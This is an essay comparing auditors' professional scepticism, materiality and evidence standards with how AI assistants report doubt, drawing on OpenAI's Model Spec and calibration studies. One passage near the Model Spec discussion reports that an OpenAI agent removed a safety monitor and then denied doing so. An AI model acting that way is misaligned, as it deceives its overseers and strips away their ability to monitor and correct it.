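# Auditors' professional scepticism as a model for how AI assistants report doubt

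## What auditing standards require, and how an AI assistant's task compares

Professional scepticism is the questioning attitude that auditing standards require of the accountants who check a company's accounts. The standards also set rules for which errors matter, how much evidence is enough, and how to report the doubt that remains. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude face similar decisions whenever part of an answer may be wrong. They have to decide whether to mention the possible error, and how sure they must be before leaving it out. Auditors have detailed written rules for such decisions, and some of those rules apply to assistants better than others.

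A company's managers prepare its financial statements, the yearly account of what it earned, owns and owes. An independent auditor examines the statements and gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. Lenders, investors and other outsiders then rely on them. *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes this arrangement. Under the standard, an audit is meant to increase the confidence readers can have in the statements. The managers stay responsible for the statements throughout. Before taking the job, the auditor must get them to agree to this, to hand over all relevant information, and to let the auditor question anyone in the company.

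A hypothetical furniture workshop has twelve employees, sales of £2 million a year and a bank loan. The owner reports a profit of £60,000. Under the loan agreement, the bank may demand its money back if profit falls below £50,000, so it reads the accounts carefully. The auditor must be just as sceptical as if the workshop were larger. According to the IAASB's *professional skepticism* web page, the concept applies in the same way under the board's separate standard for less complex entities.

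### Professional scepticism

IFAC's ISA 200 defines professional scepticism as an attitude that combines "a questioning mind" with alertness to signs that the accounts may be wrong, whether through a mistake or through fraud, and with critical assessment of the evidence.

Professional scepticism starts with a questioning mind. The workshop's owner explains that December was a strong month because a hotel ordered new furniture for its bar. That may well be true, and a sceptical auditor need not disbelieve it, but the auditor still wants to know what would show that the order was real and that it belonged in December.

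Alertness means noticing what should prompt more work. ISA 200 lists contradictory evidence, information that makes a document or a manager's reply look unreliable, conditions that may indicate fraud, and circumstances that call for checks beyond the required ones. In the workshop, the auditor might notice that the hotel's invoice is dated December and the delivery note January.

Critical assessment means judging how reliable the evidence is once the auditor has it. ISA 200 gives the example of a large amount in the accounts that rests on a single, easily falsified document, in a company with other signs of fraud risk. A delivery note that the workshop printed itself would be such a document. Auditors who lack this habit risk overlooking unusual circumstances, generalising too far from what they saw, or planning their checks on bad assumptions, according to ISA 200.

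IAASB staff repeat the definition unchanged in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), a guide to revised standards on fraud and on whether a company can stay in business. Both standards apply to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and both press auditors to look for contradicting evidence as fairly as for supporting evidence. The staff also concede that there is no single way to demonstrate scepticism, which is a problem with defining it as an attitude. The definition also leaves open whether an auditor should start from neutral scepticism (assuming neither truth nor error) or from presumptive doubt (assuming some error until evidence shows otherwise).

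### Misstatement, materiality, evidence and assurance

A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require, whether it comes from error or fraud. Suppose the workshop's accounting rules count a sale on delivery, and it delivered the hotel's furniture in January. The December accounts then show £30,000 of sales that belong to the next year. The amount is the same whether the bookkeeper mixed up the dates, which is an error, or the owner moved the sale to satisfy the bank, which is fraud. Under IFAC's ISA 200, putting an item in the wrong category or leaving out a required disclosure, such as one about a lawsuit, is also a misstatement, even if no number is wrong.

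Materiality is the size or kind of error that could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. The furniture cost the workshop £18,000 to make, so moving the sale to January cuts the year's profit by £12,000, to £48,000. That is a small amount next to sales of £2 million, but it takes profit below the bank's £50,000 line, and the bank might act on it. If the owner had reported a profit of £200,000, the same error might not have changed anyone's decision. Small errors can add up, so the auditor has to consider them together as well as individually. The auditor has no duty to find errors that are immaterial even when combined.

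Sufficient appropriate evidence is enough evidence ("sufficient"), of good enough quality ("appropriate"), to support a conclusion. Quality here means relevance and reliability. Ten copies of the hotel's invoice show that the workshop sent a bill, but they have little to do with when the furniture arrived. A signed receipt from the haulage firm is relevant, and it is probably more reliable than the workshop's own note because it comes from outside the company. The auditor needs more evidence for a riskier item and less if the evidence is better, but a large amount of weak evidence may not make up for its poor quality. The auditor also weighs missing evidence, such as the owner's refusal to confirm the delivery date in writing.

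Reasonable assurance, the level of confidence that an audit promises, is high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, to an acceptably low level. That risk depends on how likely the accounts were to contain such a misstatement before the audit and how likely the auditor's checks are to miss it. With invented numbers, if one set of accounts in five starts out materially wrong and the checks miss one such case in ten, then two audits in a hundred will miss a material misstatement. ISA 200 prescribes no such figures and treats the assessment as a matter of judgment. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance can only qualify the opinion, decline to give one, or resign where the law permits.

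ISA 200's definition of audit risk excludes false alarms, in which an auditor concludes that sound accounts are misstated. The standard treats that risk as ordinarily insignificant. This is plausible in an audit, where the company's managers can supply a missing receipt and have every reason to do so, but an AI assistant that casts doubt on its own correct answer usually has nobody to correct it.

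### The assistant's task

Suppose the workshop's owner now asks an assistant whether the company can deduct the whole cost of a new delivery van from this year's taxable profit. The assistant says yes and gives a figure and a supporting rule. It also has to report any doubt about these claims, for instance that the rule may have changed since its training, or that the answer depends on how the owner pays for the van. With every answer, the assistant has to judge claims it made itself. An auditor who had written the accounts would face the same risk of judging their own work too kindly, which the profession calls a self-review threat.

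The audience and the pace also differ. The workshop's auditor works for days or weeks on one report, which the bank, the tax office and perhaps a future buyer will all read. The assistant usually writes each answer for one person, but it writes thousands of answers a day. If one answer in a hundred contains an error that matters, 10,000 answers contain a hundred such errors. The volume also lets researchers measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. They do this by counting how often the confident answers were right, which they could not do with a single audit.

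Auditors and assistants also differ in their access to information. Managers agree in advance to open the books to the auditor, while an assistant has what the user typed, whatever its tools can fetch, and what it retained from training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what other safeguards exist. For example, it may not know whether the owner is just curious about vans or will sign the order that afternoon.

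No auditing standard applies to an AI assistant's task. The IAASB wrote its standards for audits of financial statements, and IFAC's ISA 200 extends them, with adaptation, only to other historical financial information, so they don't cover a chatbot's view on a delivery van. The revised fraud standard mentions software only as a tool that auditors use, and IAASB staff stress that using such tools does not relieve the auditor of the need for scepticism. Little published work compares auditors with AI assistants directly. The pairings below are therefore analogies, and each is inexact in some respect. In the table, a flag is a statement, in or with an answer, that some part of the answer may be wrong or that nobody has checked it. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence or knowledge is too weak.

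| Auditing concept | Counterpart for an assistant | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Managers prepare the accounts and an independent auditor checks them | The assistant writes the answer and reports doubt about it | One system does both jobs |
| Professional scepticism | Looking for signs of error in the question, the sources and the draft answer | The standard describes a person's attitude; developers mostly specify and test a model's conduct |
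| Misstatement | A claim that is false or lacks support, or an omission that misleads | Accounting rules settle what counts as correct; most questions come with no such rulebook |
| Materiality | An error that could change what the user does | The auditor considers a known class of readers; the assistant has to guess one person's purpose |
| Sufficient appropriate evidence | The sources, calculations and tool results behind a claim | Much of an answer comes from training, which leaves no document to inspect |
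| Reasonable assurance | Enough confidence to state a claim without a flag | An audit promises one high level; the level an answer needs varies with the stakes |
| Audit risk | The chance that a material error reaches the user without a flag | Auditing leaves out false alarms; for an assistant, needless flags are a regular cost |
| Qualifying an opinion, declining to give one, or resigning | A flag on part of the answer, or abstention | Auditors choose among a few set forms; an assistant words each flag afresh |

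### What developers ask of their models

The closest equivalent to an auditing standard for AI assistants is the guidance their developers publish on intended behaviour. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) advised, as a rule of thumb, that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The case for expressing it is stronger when the uncertainty is greater or when relying on a wrong answer could do more harm.

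OpenAI's rule is close to materiality, since both concern the reader's decision. But auditors ask whether the error itself would change that decision, while OpenAI's rule depends on whether being told about the doubt would. The rule therefore takes into account how likely the error is, which auditors consider separately when they assess risk. For example, a wrong drug dose is a highly material error, but if the chance that the dose is wrong is one in a hundred million, a warning should not change the reader's decision, and the model can leave it out under OpenAI's rule.

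The 2025 Spec also ranked the possible results of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A right answer ranks lower if it is hedged, so the ranking takes account of false alarms, which audit risk ignores. OpenAI added that models should not respond to this ranking by hiding their uncertainty, but should try to reduce it by reasoning or using tools.

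OpenAI's order ranks the outcomes but doesn't set how much better one is than the next, so it leaves open how likely a hedged answer must be to be right before it is better than no answer. Suppose, using invented values, that a hedged right answer is worth 0.8, no answer is worth 0, and a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.5. A hedged answer is then better than silence if its chance of being right exceeds about 38 per cent. If a wrong answer is instead worth −4, as it might be for medical advice, the threshold rises to about 83 per cent. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's order. The instruction to take more care when stakes are high supports raising the threshold, but the model still has to judge by how much.

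OpenAI's 2025 text illustrates its guidance with worked examples. One concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, and a model that remembers it should simply give it; adding "if I remember correctly" is a minor fault. The model has no reason to remember the hash of "gremlin", so it should admit uncertainty and recommend a tool that can compute it. In another example, the user wants a poem whose lines all have exactly nine or thirteen syllables. Models count syllables badly, so the poem should come with a suggestion to double-check, and the same poem without that suggestion is a violation. On a hard mathematics problem, a confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is giving up at once and saying the question is too hard. A flawed solution is only a minor fault if the model points out the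 doubtful assumption behind it.

OpenAI preferred ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" and told models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. Models could flag doubt beside the doubtful part or at the end. Under the Spec, deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding also counted as lying by omission. Misstatements in auditing likewise include omissions. But the section on uncertainty was a guideline, the lowest rank of instruction in the Spec, so users and developers could override it implicitly, through context. The rule against lying ranked higher and gave way only to explicit instructions, whereas a company cannot override its auditor's scepticism either implicitly or explicitly.

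OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice in ways that bear on doubt. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. The larger revision came on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, and organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A new section on human oversight goes further than the example of the owner and the van would require. The model should make errors and risks visible and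 should not evade monitoring or correction, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

How much changed for the reader of an ordinary answer is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the new one similar in philosophy and in practice. But OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, so the ranking and stock phrases above are best read as its position in 2025, and they may not all survive word for word.

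Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude starts from character and appeals to the way a conscientious professional would act. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. How a conscientious professional would act depends on the profession. A defence lawyer can be conscientious while presenting one side of a case, but an auditor who did that with the evidence on a company's accounts would be breaking the rules. For reporting one's own doubts, the auditor looks like the better guide.

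These documents also bind less tightly than auditing standards do. Under IFAC's ISA 200, auditors may not state in their report that they followed the standards unless they complied with every relevant one. OpenAI publishes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that the models fall short. In their March 2026 account of how they write and apply the Spec, OpenAI staff list calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques and fail in their own ways. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec, the later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, a score that covers much besides uncertainty. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more pointed case. A week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed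 that one of its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

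## Deciding how doubtful to be at the start

The workshop's owner says the hotel's furniture left the building in December, and the auditor has not yet seen a receipt. The auditor's initial estimate of how likely this statement is to be wrong affects how much evidence the auditor will ask for, and the profession has never agreed on what that estimate should be. An AI assistant has the same problem when deciding how much to doubt its own draft answer.

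### Neutral scepticism and presumptive doubt

Auditors of companies listed in the United States answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under its *AS 1000*, exercising scepticism includes "Not assuming that management is honest or dishonest". Auditors must also weigh supporting and contradicting evidence objectively, and must not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. This is neutral scepticism, under which the workshop's auditor would neither believe nor disbelieve the owner, and would go and find the receipt.

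Others want auditors to begin with some suspicion. Bell and colleagues argued in 2005 that an auditor should assume some dishonesty by managers until evidence shows otherwise, a position called presumptive doubt. Forensic accountants, who investigate suspected frauds, already work this way, and in 2000 a US review body, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, recommended adding a forensic-style phase to ordinary audits. Quadackers's 2009 doctoral thesis, *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments*, traces this history and cites the kind of evidence that made presumptive doubt attractive. In 60 per cent of a set of fraud-related enforcement cases brought by the US securities regulator, the auditors had shown too little scepticism. Because enforcement cases only cover audits that went wrong, they can't show how often extra suspicion would have been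 wasted on honest companies.

Cushing (2000) took the neutral side and defined it more exactly. In his view, a sceptical auditor should try to form unbiased beliefs, leaning towards neither trust nor suspicion. If one in ten statements of a given kind turns out to be wrong, the auditor should start by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the next one is wrong. "Assuming neither honesty nor dishonesty" could instead suggest starting at 50 per cent, but an auditor who thought every manager as likely as not to be lying would be more suspicious than most supporters of presumptive doubt. Neutrality also cannot mean withholding judgment on everything, as the Greek philosopher Pyrrho did, because banks want an opinion on the accounts.

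In 2014 the accounting researchers Steven Glover and Douglas Prawitt proposed treating the two views as positions on a continuum. An auditor would stay near neutral for low-risk items, then move towards presumptive doubt and gather more evidence as the risk rises. In the workshop audit, the auditor would be neutral about the stationery bill but suspicious of the December sale, because the loan agreement gives the owner a motive to move it.

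If the risk assessment is sound, it settles much of the dispute. A motive to cheat is evidence, so an accurate assessor would also start with more doubt about the December sale than about the stationery. The remaining disagreement is over whether an auditor should assume more error in an item than the facts about that kind of item support.

### What the revised fraud standard changed

International auditing standards have moved away from trusting managers, though not as far as suspecting them. The older version of ISA 240, the IAASB's standard on fraud, told auditors to remember that fraud was possible whatever their past experience of the managers' honesty. The 2025 revision keeps this duty but drops the mention of past experience. According to IAASB staff, the auditor should come to each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". Some commenters on the draft thought the deletion was a mistake,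 because the old wording reminded auditors to set their earlier beliefs aside. In its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the IAASB agrees that this was the intention but argues that mentioning past experience could draw auditors' attention away from the current year.

The board also deleted a sentence that let auditors accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms worried that readers would take the deletion as a new duty to authenticate documents. Regulators thought the board should also delete the same idea from ISA 200, the general standard. The board kept the deletion but passed the question about ISA 200 to another project team, so the general permission to accept documents remains for now. Auditors still have no duty to design checks that look for forgeries, but if something makes them doubt a document, they must investigate.

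A proposal to write a "suspicious mindset" into the standard failed. The IAASB also rejected stronger verbs such as "challenge", because they would make an ordinary audit harder to distinguish from a forensic one. The resulting standard is close to neutral scepticism, but allows less benefit of the doubt than before.

If neutral means accurate, however, an auditor who starts afresh each year ignores useful evidence. Ten years of honest accounts are evidence about the eleventh, though weaker evidence than they seem, because ten years of undetected fraud would look much the same. Similarly, if an assistant has answered nine of a user's tax questions correctly, its record is evidence about the tenth answer, but only weak evidence if the tenth question is about a rule that changed last month.

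### Doubting and acting on doubt

Nelson's 2009 review separates sceptical judgment, which is what the auditor believes about the risk of error, from sceptical action, which is what the auditor does about it, such as ringing the haulage firm. In Nelson's model, an auditor's traits, knowledge and incentives shape the judgment, and experience and training add to the knowledge. Doubt leads to action only once it passes some threshold. According to *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, by Nolder and Kadous, the same influences in the model also affect whether doubt leads to action. The workshop's auditor may think the December date looks wrong and still not make the call, because the fee is fixed and the owner is getting impatient.

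Nelson defined a sceptical auditor as one whose conclusions and choices show "a heightened assessment of the risk" that a claim is false, given what the auditor knows. The word "heightened" puts this definition nearer to presumptive doubt than to neutrality. Quadackers objects that it describes how scepticism shows itself rather than what scepticism is. Evil, for example, isn't defined as setting fire to schools, even though an evil person might do that. Quadackers prefers another of Nelson's formulations, that a sceptical auditor needs more convincing before accepting a claim.

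An auditor can be too sceptical. Nelson warned that very sceptical auditors could design needlessly expensive audits, and Nolder and Kadous accept that auditors can overestimate risk and collect evidence they don't need. They don't settle what level of scepticism is best, and note that researchers and regulators mostly worry about too little. An auditor can be too sceptical in judgment, by believing that an error is more likely than it is, or in action, by estimating the risk correctly but demanding more proof than it deserves.

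### Which view predicts what auditors do

Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, tested the two views on 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands. To represent neutrality, they used a 30-item scale by the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt, which covers habits such as questioning what one hears, waiting for more information before deciding, and resisting persuasion. To represent presumptive doubt, they used the psychologist Julian Rotter's 1967 scale of trust in other people, reversed so that a high score meant distrust. Distrust predicted sceptical judgments and decisions better than Hurtt's scale did, particularly when the client was riskier.

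The 2009 thesis describes the method in more detail. Its 376 auditors probably include the same 96, since one of its four firms supplied exactly that number and those auditors completed both scales. Each auditor read about a company whose gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods, had risen unexpectedly. The finance director blamed a change in the mix of products sold. Some auditors read that the managers were cautious and followed their own controls. The rest read that the managers cut corners, argued with the auditor and earned bonuses tied to profit. The auditors then estimated the likelihood that the explanation was right and the likelihood of fraud, listed other possible explanations, and set a budget of hours, knowing that last year's audit took 100 hours.

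The description of the managers had the biggest effect on auditors' fraud estimates. In Quadackers's analysis of the trust scale, auditors who read about the corner-cutting managers put the chance of fraud about 23 percentage points higher than those who read about the cautious managers. Among auditors who read about the corner-cutting managers, those one standard deviation less trusting than average gave estimates about 8.5 points higher. Trust made no significant difference when the managers were cautious. Hurtt's scale had no significant link with the fraud estimates in either case.

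The results were different for planned work, where auditors with high scores on Hurtt's scale budgeted slightly more hours, but the effect was only marginally significant. The trust scale had no significant link with hours. The comparison is rough because the two analyses covered partly different auditors, but it suggests that distrust affects what auditors believe more than how much checking they plan, a gap that Nelson's model predicts.

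Quadackers and colleagues conclude that their results support presumptive doubt, since the standards require more scepticism when risk is higher. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the case had no right answer and so nobody can say whether the distrustful auditors judged it better. The experiment also treated more doubt as more scepticism, measuring it by higher fraud estimates, more explanations involving error and more hours. An auditor who correctly decided that the finance director was telling the truth would have scored as unsceptical. A scale of distrust was therefore more likely to predict the scores.

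The generality of its items can't fully explain why Hurtt's scale predicted weakly. Nolder and Kadous suggest that an item such as whether learning is exciting is too general to predict how much evidence someone will want in a particular audit. But Rotter's items, which are about salesmen, politicians and strangers, are no closer to auditing, and they predicted more.

Another finding in the thesis is more useful for designing an assistant. In a subset of 291 auditors, senior staff trusted people more than junior staff did, yet partners made the most sceptical judgments and decisions. Quadackers suggests that auditors learn careful ways of gathering evidence as they become more senior. If that is right, a person can think fairly well of others and still check their figures.

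### Calibration and the cost of presuming error

An assistant's starting doubt can be a number, which someone can compare with results to test the assistant's calibration. A model is calibrated if 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that always reports 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user find the wrong answers.

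Suppose that an assistant makes 1,000 claims about tax, and 100 of them are wrong. One warning sign is that the only source it found is several years old. The sign appears with 60 per cent of the wrong claims and 15 per cent of the right ones, or 60 wrong claims and 135 right ones. So 31 per cent of the 195 claims with the sign are wrong. If the assistant starts from the true error rate of 10 per cent and allows correctly for the sign, it will report a 31 per cent chance of error. If it starts from 30 per cent, to be on the safe side, the same calculation gives 63 per cent.

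| Warning sign | Claims | Actually wrong | Reported from a 10% start | Reported from a 30% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 195 | 60 (31%) | 31% | 63% |
| Absent | 805 | 40 (5%) | 5% | 17% |

The warning sign is four times as common among wrong claims as among right ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds of error by four. Starting with a 30 per cent chance of error instead of 10 per cent also multiplies the odds by nearly four. The presumption therefore has about the same effect as a second, independent warning sign, even though nobody has seen one.

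Nelson's separation suggests that the assistant would do better to report the neutral probability, 31 per cent, and be cautious in what it does next, such as by looking up the current rule or advising the owner to ask an accountant. This is an inference from the auditing model, and no one appears to have tested it on assistants in this form, but the numbers show how it would help.

Suppose the workshop's owner, asking about the van, would ring an accountant if the chance of error were above 20 per cent and drop the purchase if it were above 50. The owner would ring the accountant if the assistant reported 31 per cent, but would give up the van if it reported 63 per cent, although more than two thirds of such claims are right. The owner's rule was already cautious, and by reporting 63 per cent the assistant would add its own caution without saying so. Another user, with more or less to lose,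 would have different limits and could apply them to the 31 per cent just as well. The honest figure of 31 per cent also matches the results, since 60 of the 195 claims turn out wrong.

If the assistant never shows the number and only decides whether to act, the two methods can lead to the same decisions. Starting at 30 per cent and acting when the updated estimate passes 50 is equivalent to starting at 10 and acting at about 21. The second version shows how cautious the assistant is, so its developer can debate the threshold and change it.

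The proposal depends on knowing the true starting rate. If 30 per cent of the claims were wrong, reporting a 63 per cent chance of error would be calibrated and reporting 31 per cent would be overconfident. A developer who has measured a 30 per cent error rate should use it, and doing so would be accurate rather than presumptively doubtful. A single average for all tax questions isn't enough, because claims about recent rules may be wrong far more often than claims about old ones. Glover and Prawitt's continuum applies here, provided that the position on it is based on measured error rates.

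Auditors have a reason for suspicion that an assistant checking its own arithmetic does not, because a dishonest manager removes warning signs. If this meant that the sign appeared with only 20 per cent of wrong claims, its absence would lower the chance of error from 10 per cent to only 9.5, instead of to 5. An assistant reading documents that a user or a third party supplied may have to allow for this. But it can do so by giving less weight to the absence of warning signs, without raising its starting estimate for everything.

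A harder problem is that readers infer doubt from what an assistant does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count hedging and refusing to answer among the signals that users read as low confidence. If the assistant recommends an accountant when its answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the owner may well conclude that the answer is unreliable. The assistant would have to explain, for instance, that the figure is probably right but that a mistake would bring a large tax bill.

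### Where a model's confidence comes from

All of this requires the assistant to have a usable estimate of its own chance of error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the three common ways to get one.

The most direct way to estimate a model's doubt is to use token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products, so researchers often adjust for length. But the result applies to one particular wording, and a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same correct answer. Companies that sell access to their models also often don't show users these probabilities.

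Another way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. If it answers that the van qualifies in eight of ten runs, the confidence is 80 per cent. This takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it ten times.

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask for it in words or as a percentage. This works with any model, but the answer changes with the phrasing of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it also doesn't separate a poor internal signal from words that fail to match the signal. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Users normally see only the statements. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to make calibration worse, even where it improves accuracy.

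### How well calibrated current models are

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. The questions covered physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly reports 25 per cent scores 0.1875.

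Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind Google's previous generation of models.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can score worse than the honest guesser without being miscalibrated. The model that always reports 70 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it would score 0.21, which is worse than the guesser. Flash-Lite's score is well above 0.25, which does show miscalibration, because no calibrated set of reports can be expected to score worse than 0.25.

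The direction of the errors is more useful for deciding how doubtful a model should be at the start. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about the physical puzzles and the exact words. The stronger models mostly reported 25 per cent confidence on the facts they could hardly know, but were right more often than that. The researchers consider underconfidence the safer fault in most uses. Even so, adding the same amount of doubt to every model's reports would make Flash-Lite's more accurate and Opus's less accurate, which is a good argument against using one presumption for every model.

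A model's stated confidence can also be fairly accurate on average but far off at some levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logical proofs, sorted their answers into bands by stated confidence, and measured the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each band. Averaged over all answers, the gap was 12 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5, which the study describes as respectable. But in their worst bands the gap was 50 points for GPT-5.2 and 75 for Gemini 3.1. The average gives little weight to bands that a model seldom uses, so a user who gets one of those answers could be badly misled. At the highest level of confidence, where a user is least likely to check, the gap was less than one point for GPT-5.2, 5 for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

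Both studies cover models from early 2026 or before and use questions with clear right answers. For an open question like the owner's, researchers have not agreed on how to define an answer's confidence or its correctness. Developers publish little that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included calibration figures, but later releases did not.

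## Deciding which possible errors are worth mentioning

An assistant that could put an accurate probability on every claim would still have to choose which doubts to report. A long answer may contain thirty claims, none of them certain, and if the assistant flagged them all, the reader could miss the one doubt they needed to know about. Auditors have the same problem with errors in accounts. They deal with much of it before they find any errors, by deciding how large an error must be to matter.

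### The auditor's thresholds

Two standards set out the procedure. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010) covers how auditors choose thresholds, and ISA 450 covers what they do with the errors they find. UK auditors follow ISA 450 in the version from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025). ISA 320 may change, since the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules a revision to start in 2027 and finish in 2029.

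A furniture manufacturer much larger than the workshop has a profit before tax of £20 million. Its auditor starts by picking a benchmark, a figure in the accounts that readers watch. For a business run for profit, this is often profit before tax. If profit swings widely from year to year, revenue may be better. If an owner takes most of the profit as salary, as the workshop's owner might, the auditor can add the salary back.

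The auditor then applies a percentage to the benchmark. ISA 320 gives the examples of 5 per cent of profit before tax for a manufacturer and 1 per cent of revenue for a not-for-profit body, but leaves the percentage to the auditor's judgment. Five per cent of £20 million gives an overall materiality of £1 million.

The auditor plans the checks around a figure lower than £1 million, which the standards call performance materiality, because several smaller errors could add up to more than £1 million and every set of checks misses something. If the lower figure is £750,000, the remaining £250,000 is a margin for errors that nobody finds. Some items, such as directors' pay, need their own lower threshold because readers would react to a smaller error in them.

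The auditor may also set an amount, say £50,000, below which errors are "clearly trivial" and need not go on the list of errors found. The FRC's text of ISA 450 distinguishes "clearly trivial" from "not material". An error of £300,000 is too small to matter by itself, but the auditor still lists it. If it is unclear whether an error is trivial, the auditor lists that too.

Suppose the checks show that the manufacturer has overvalued its timber by £400,000. The auditor then finds that a supplier's bill for another £400,000 is missing from the accounts. The total of £800,000 is still below £1 million, but ISA 450 now requires the auditor to reconsider the audit plan, because undetected errors could take the total over the limit. Further work finds that the company counted some sales too early, which added another £400,000 to profit. The three errors total £1.2 million, which is material even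 though no single error or pair of errors is.

The auditor asks the managers to correct everything on the list, including errors too small to matter. If they refuse, the auditor has to find out why and then decide whether the remaining errors are material, separately or together. A large error still matters when another one offsets it. For example, if the company has materially overstated its sales, the accounts are wrong even if it has overstated its costs by the same amount and the profit is correct.

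### Why a small amount can be material

By the late 1990s some American companies and auditors were treating any error below 5 per cent as immaterial. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, rejected this in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). They did not object to using 5 per cent as an initial step, but called it "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality".

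If the manufacturer made £19.9 million last year and reports £20 million this year, an overstatement of £200,000, only 1 per cent of profit, would lead investors to believe that profit rose when it fell. The bulletin lists nine circumstances that can make a small error material, and several have close parallels in an assistant's answers. The parallels in the table are analogies and do not come from the SEC.

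| Circumstance in the SEC's bulletin | Small error in an assistant's answer with a similar effect |
|---|---|
| The error turns a loss into a profit | A missing "not" turns advice against a step into advice for it |
| It affects compliance with a loan agreement or regulation | A filing deadline is one day too late |
| It masks a change in a trend | One wrong figure makes falling sales look steady |
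| It concerns a part of the business that managers have described as important | The wrong number is the one that the user asked about |
| The item is capable of precise measurement | A sum is wrong that a calculator would have settled |

The SEC's staff also warned against assuming that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial. Managers who shift profit by 1 per cent presumably believe that investors will notice, and their belief is evidence that the amount matters. Even an immaterial misstatement can be unlawful if intentional.

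The same limit makes sense for an assistant. Materiality can help it decide which doubts to leave out, but doesn't excuse stating something it knows is false. It should correct a date it knows is wrong, even if little depends on it. And it should not claim to have run a test on some code when it didn't, even if the code would almost certainly have passed.

### A dose and a date

A parent asks an assistant how much fever syrup to give a four-year-old and, out of curiosity, what year the drug first went on sale. The assistant answers both questions, and is 98 per cent sure of the dose and 80 per cent sure of the year. If it flagged the claim more likely to be wrong, it would warn the parent about the year, even though a wrong dose could harm the child.

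An auditor would first consider what an error would change. The parent will do nothing differently if the year is wrong, but may harm the child if the dose is wrong. A simple rule that combines this with the chance of error is to mention a doubt if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the probability that the claim is wrong, *L* is the harm that a flag could prevent if it is wrong, and *c* is the burden of the flag, mainly the reader's time and attention. The rule is ordinary expected-value arithmetic and appears in neither auditing standard.

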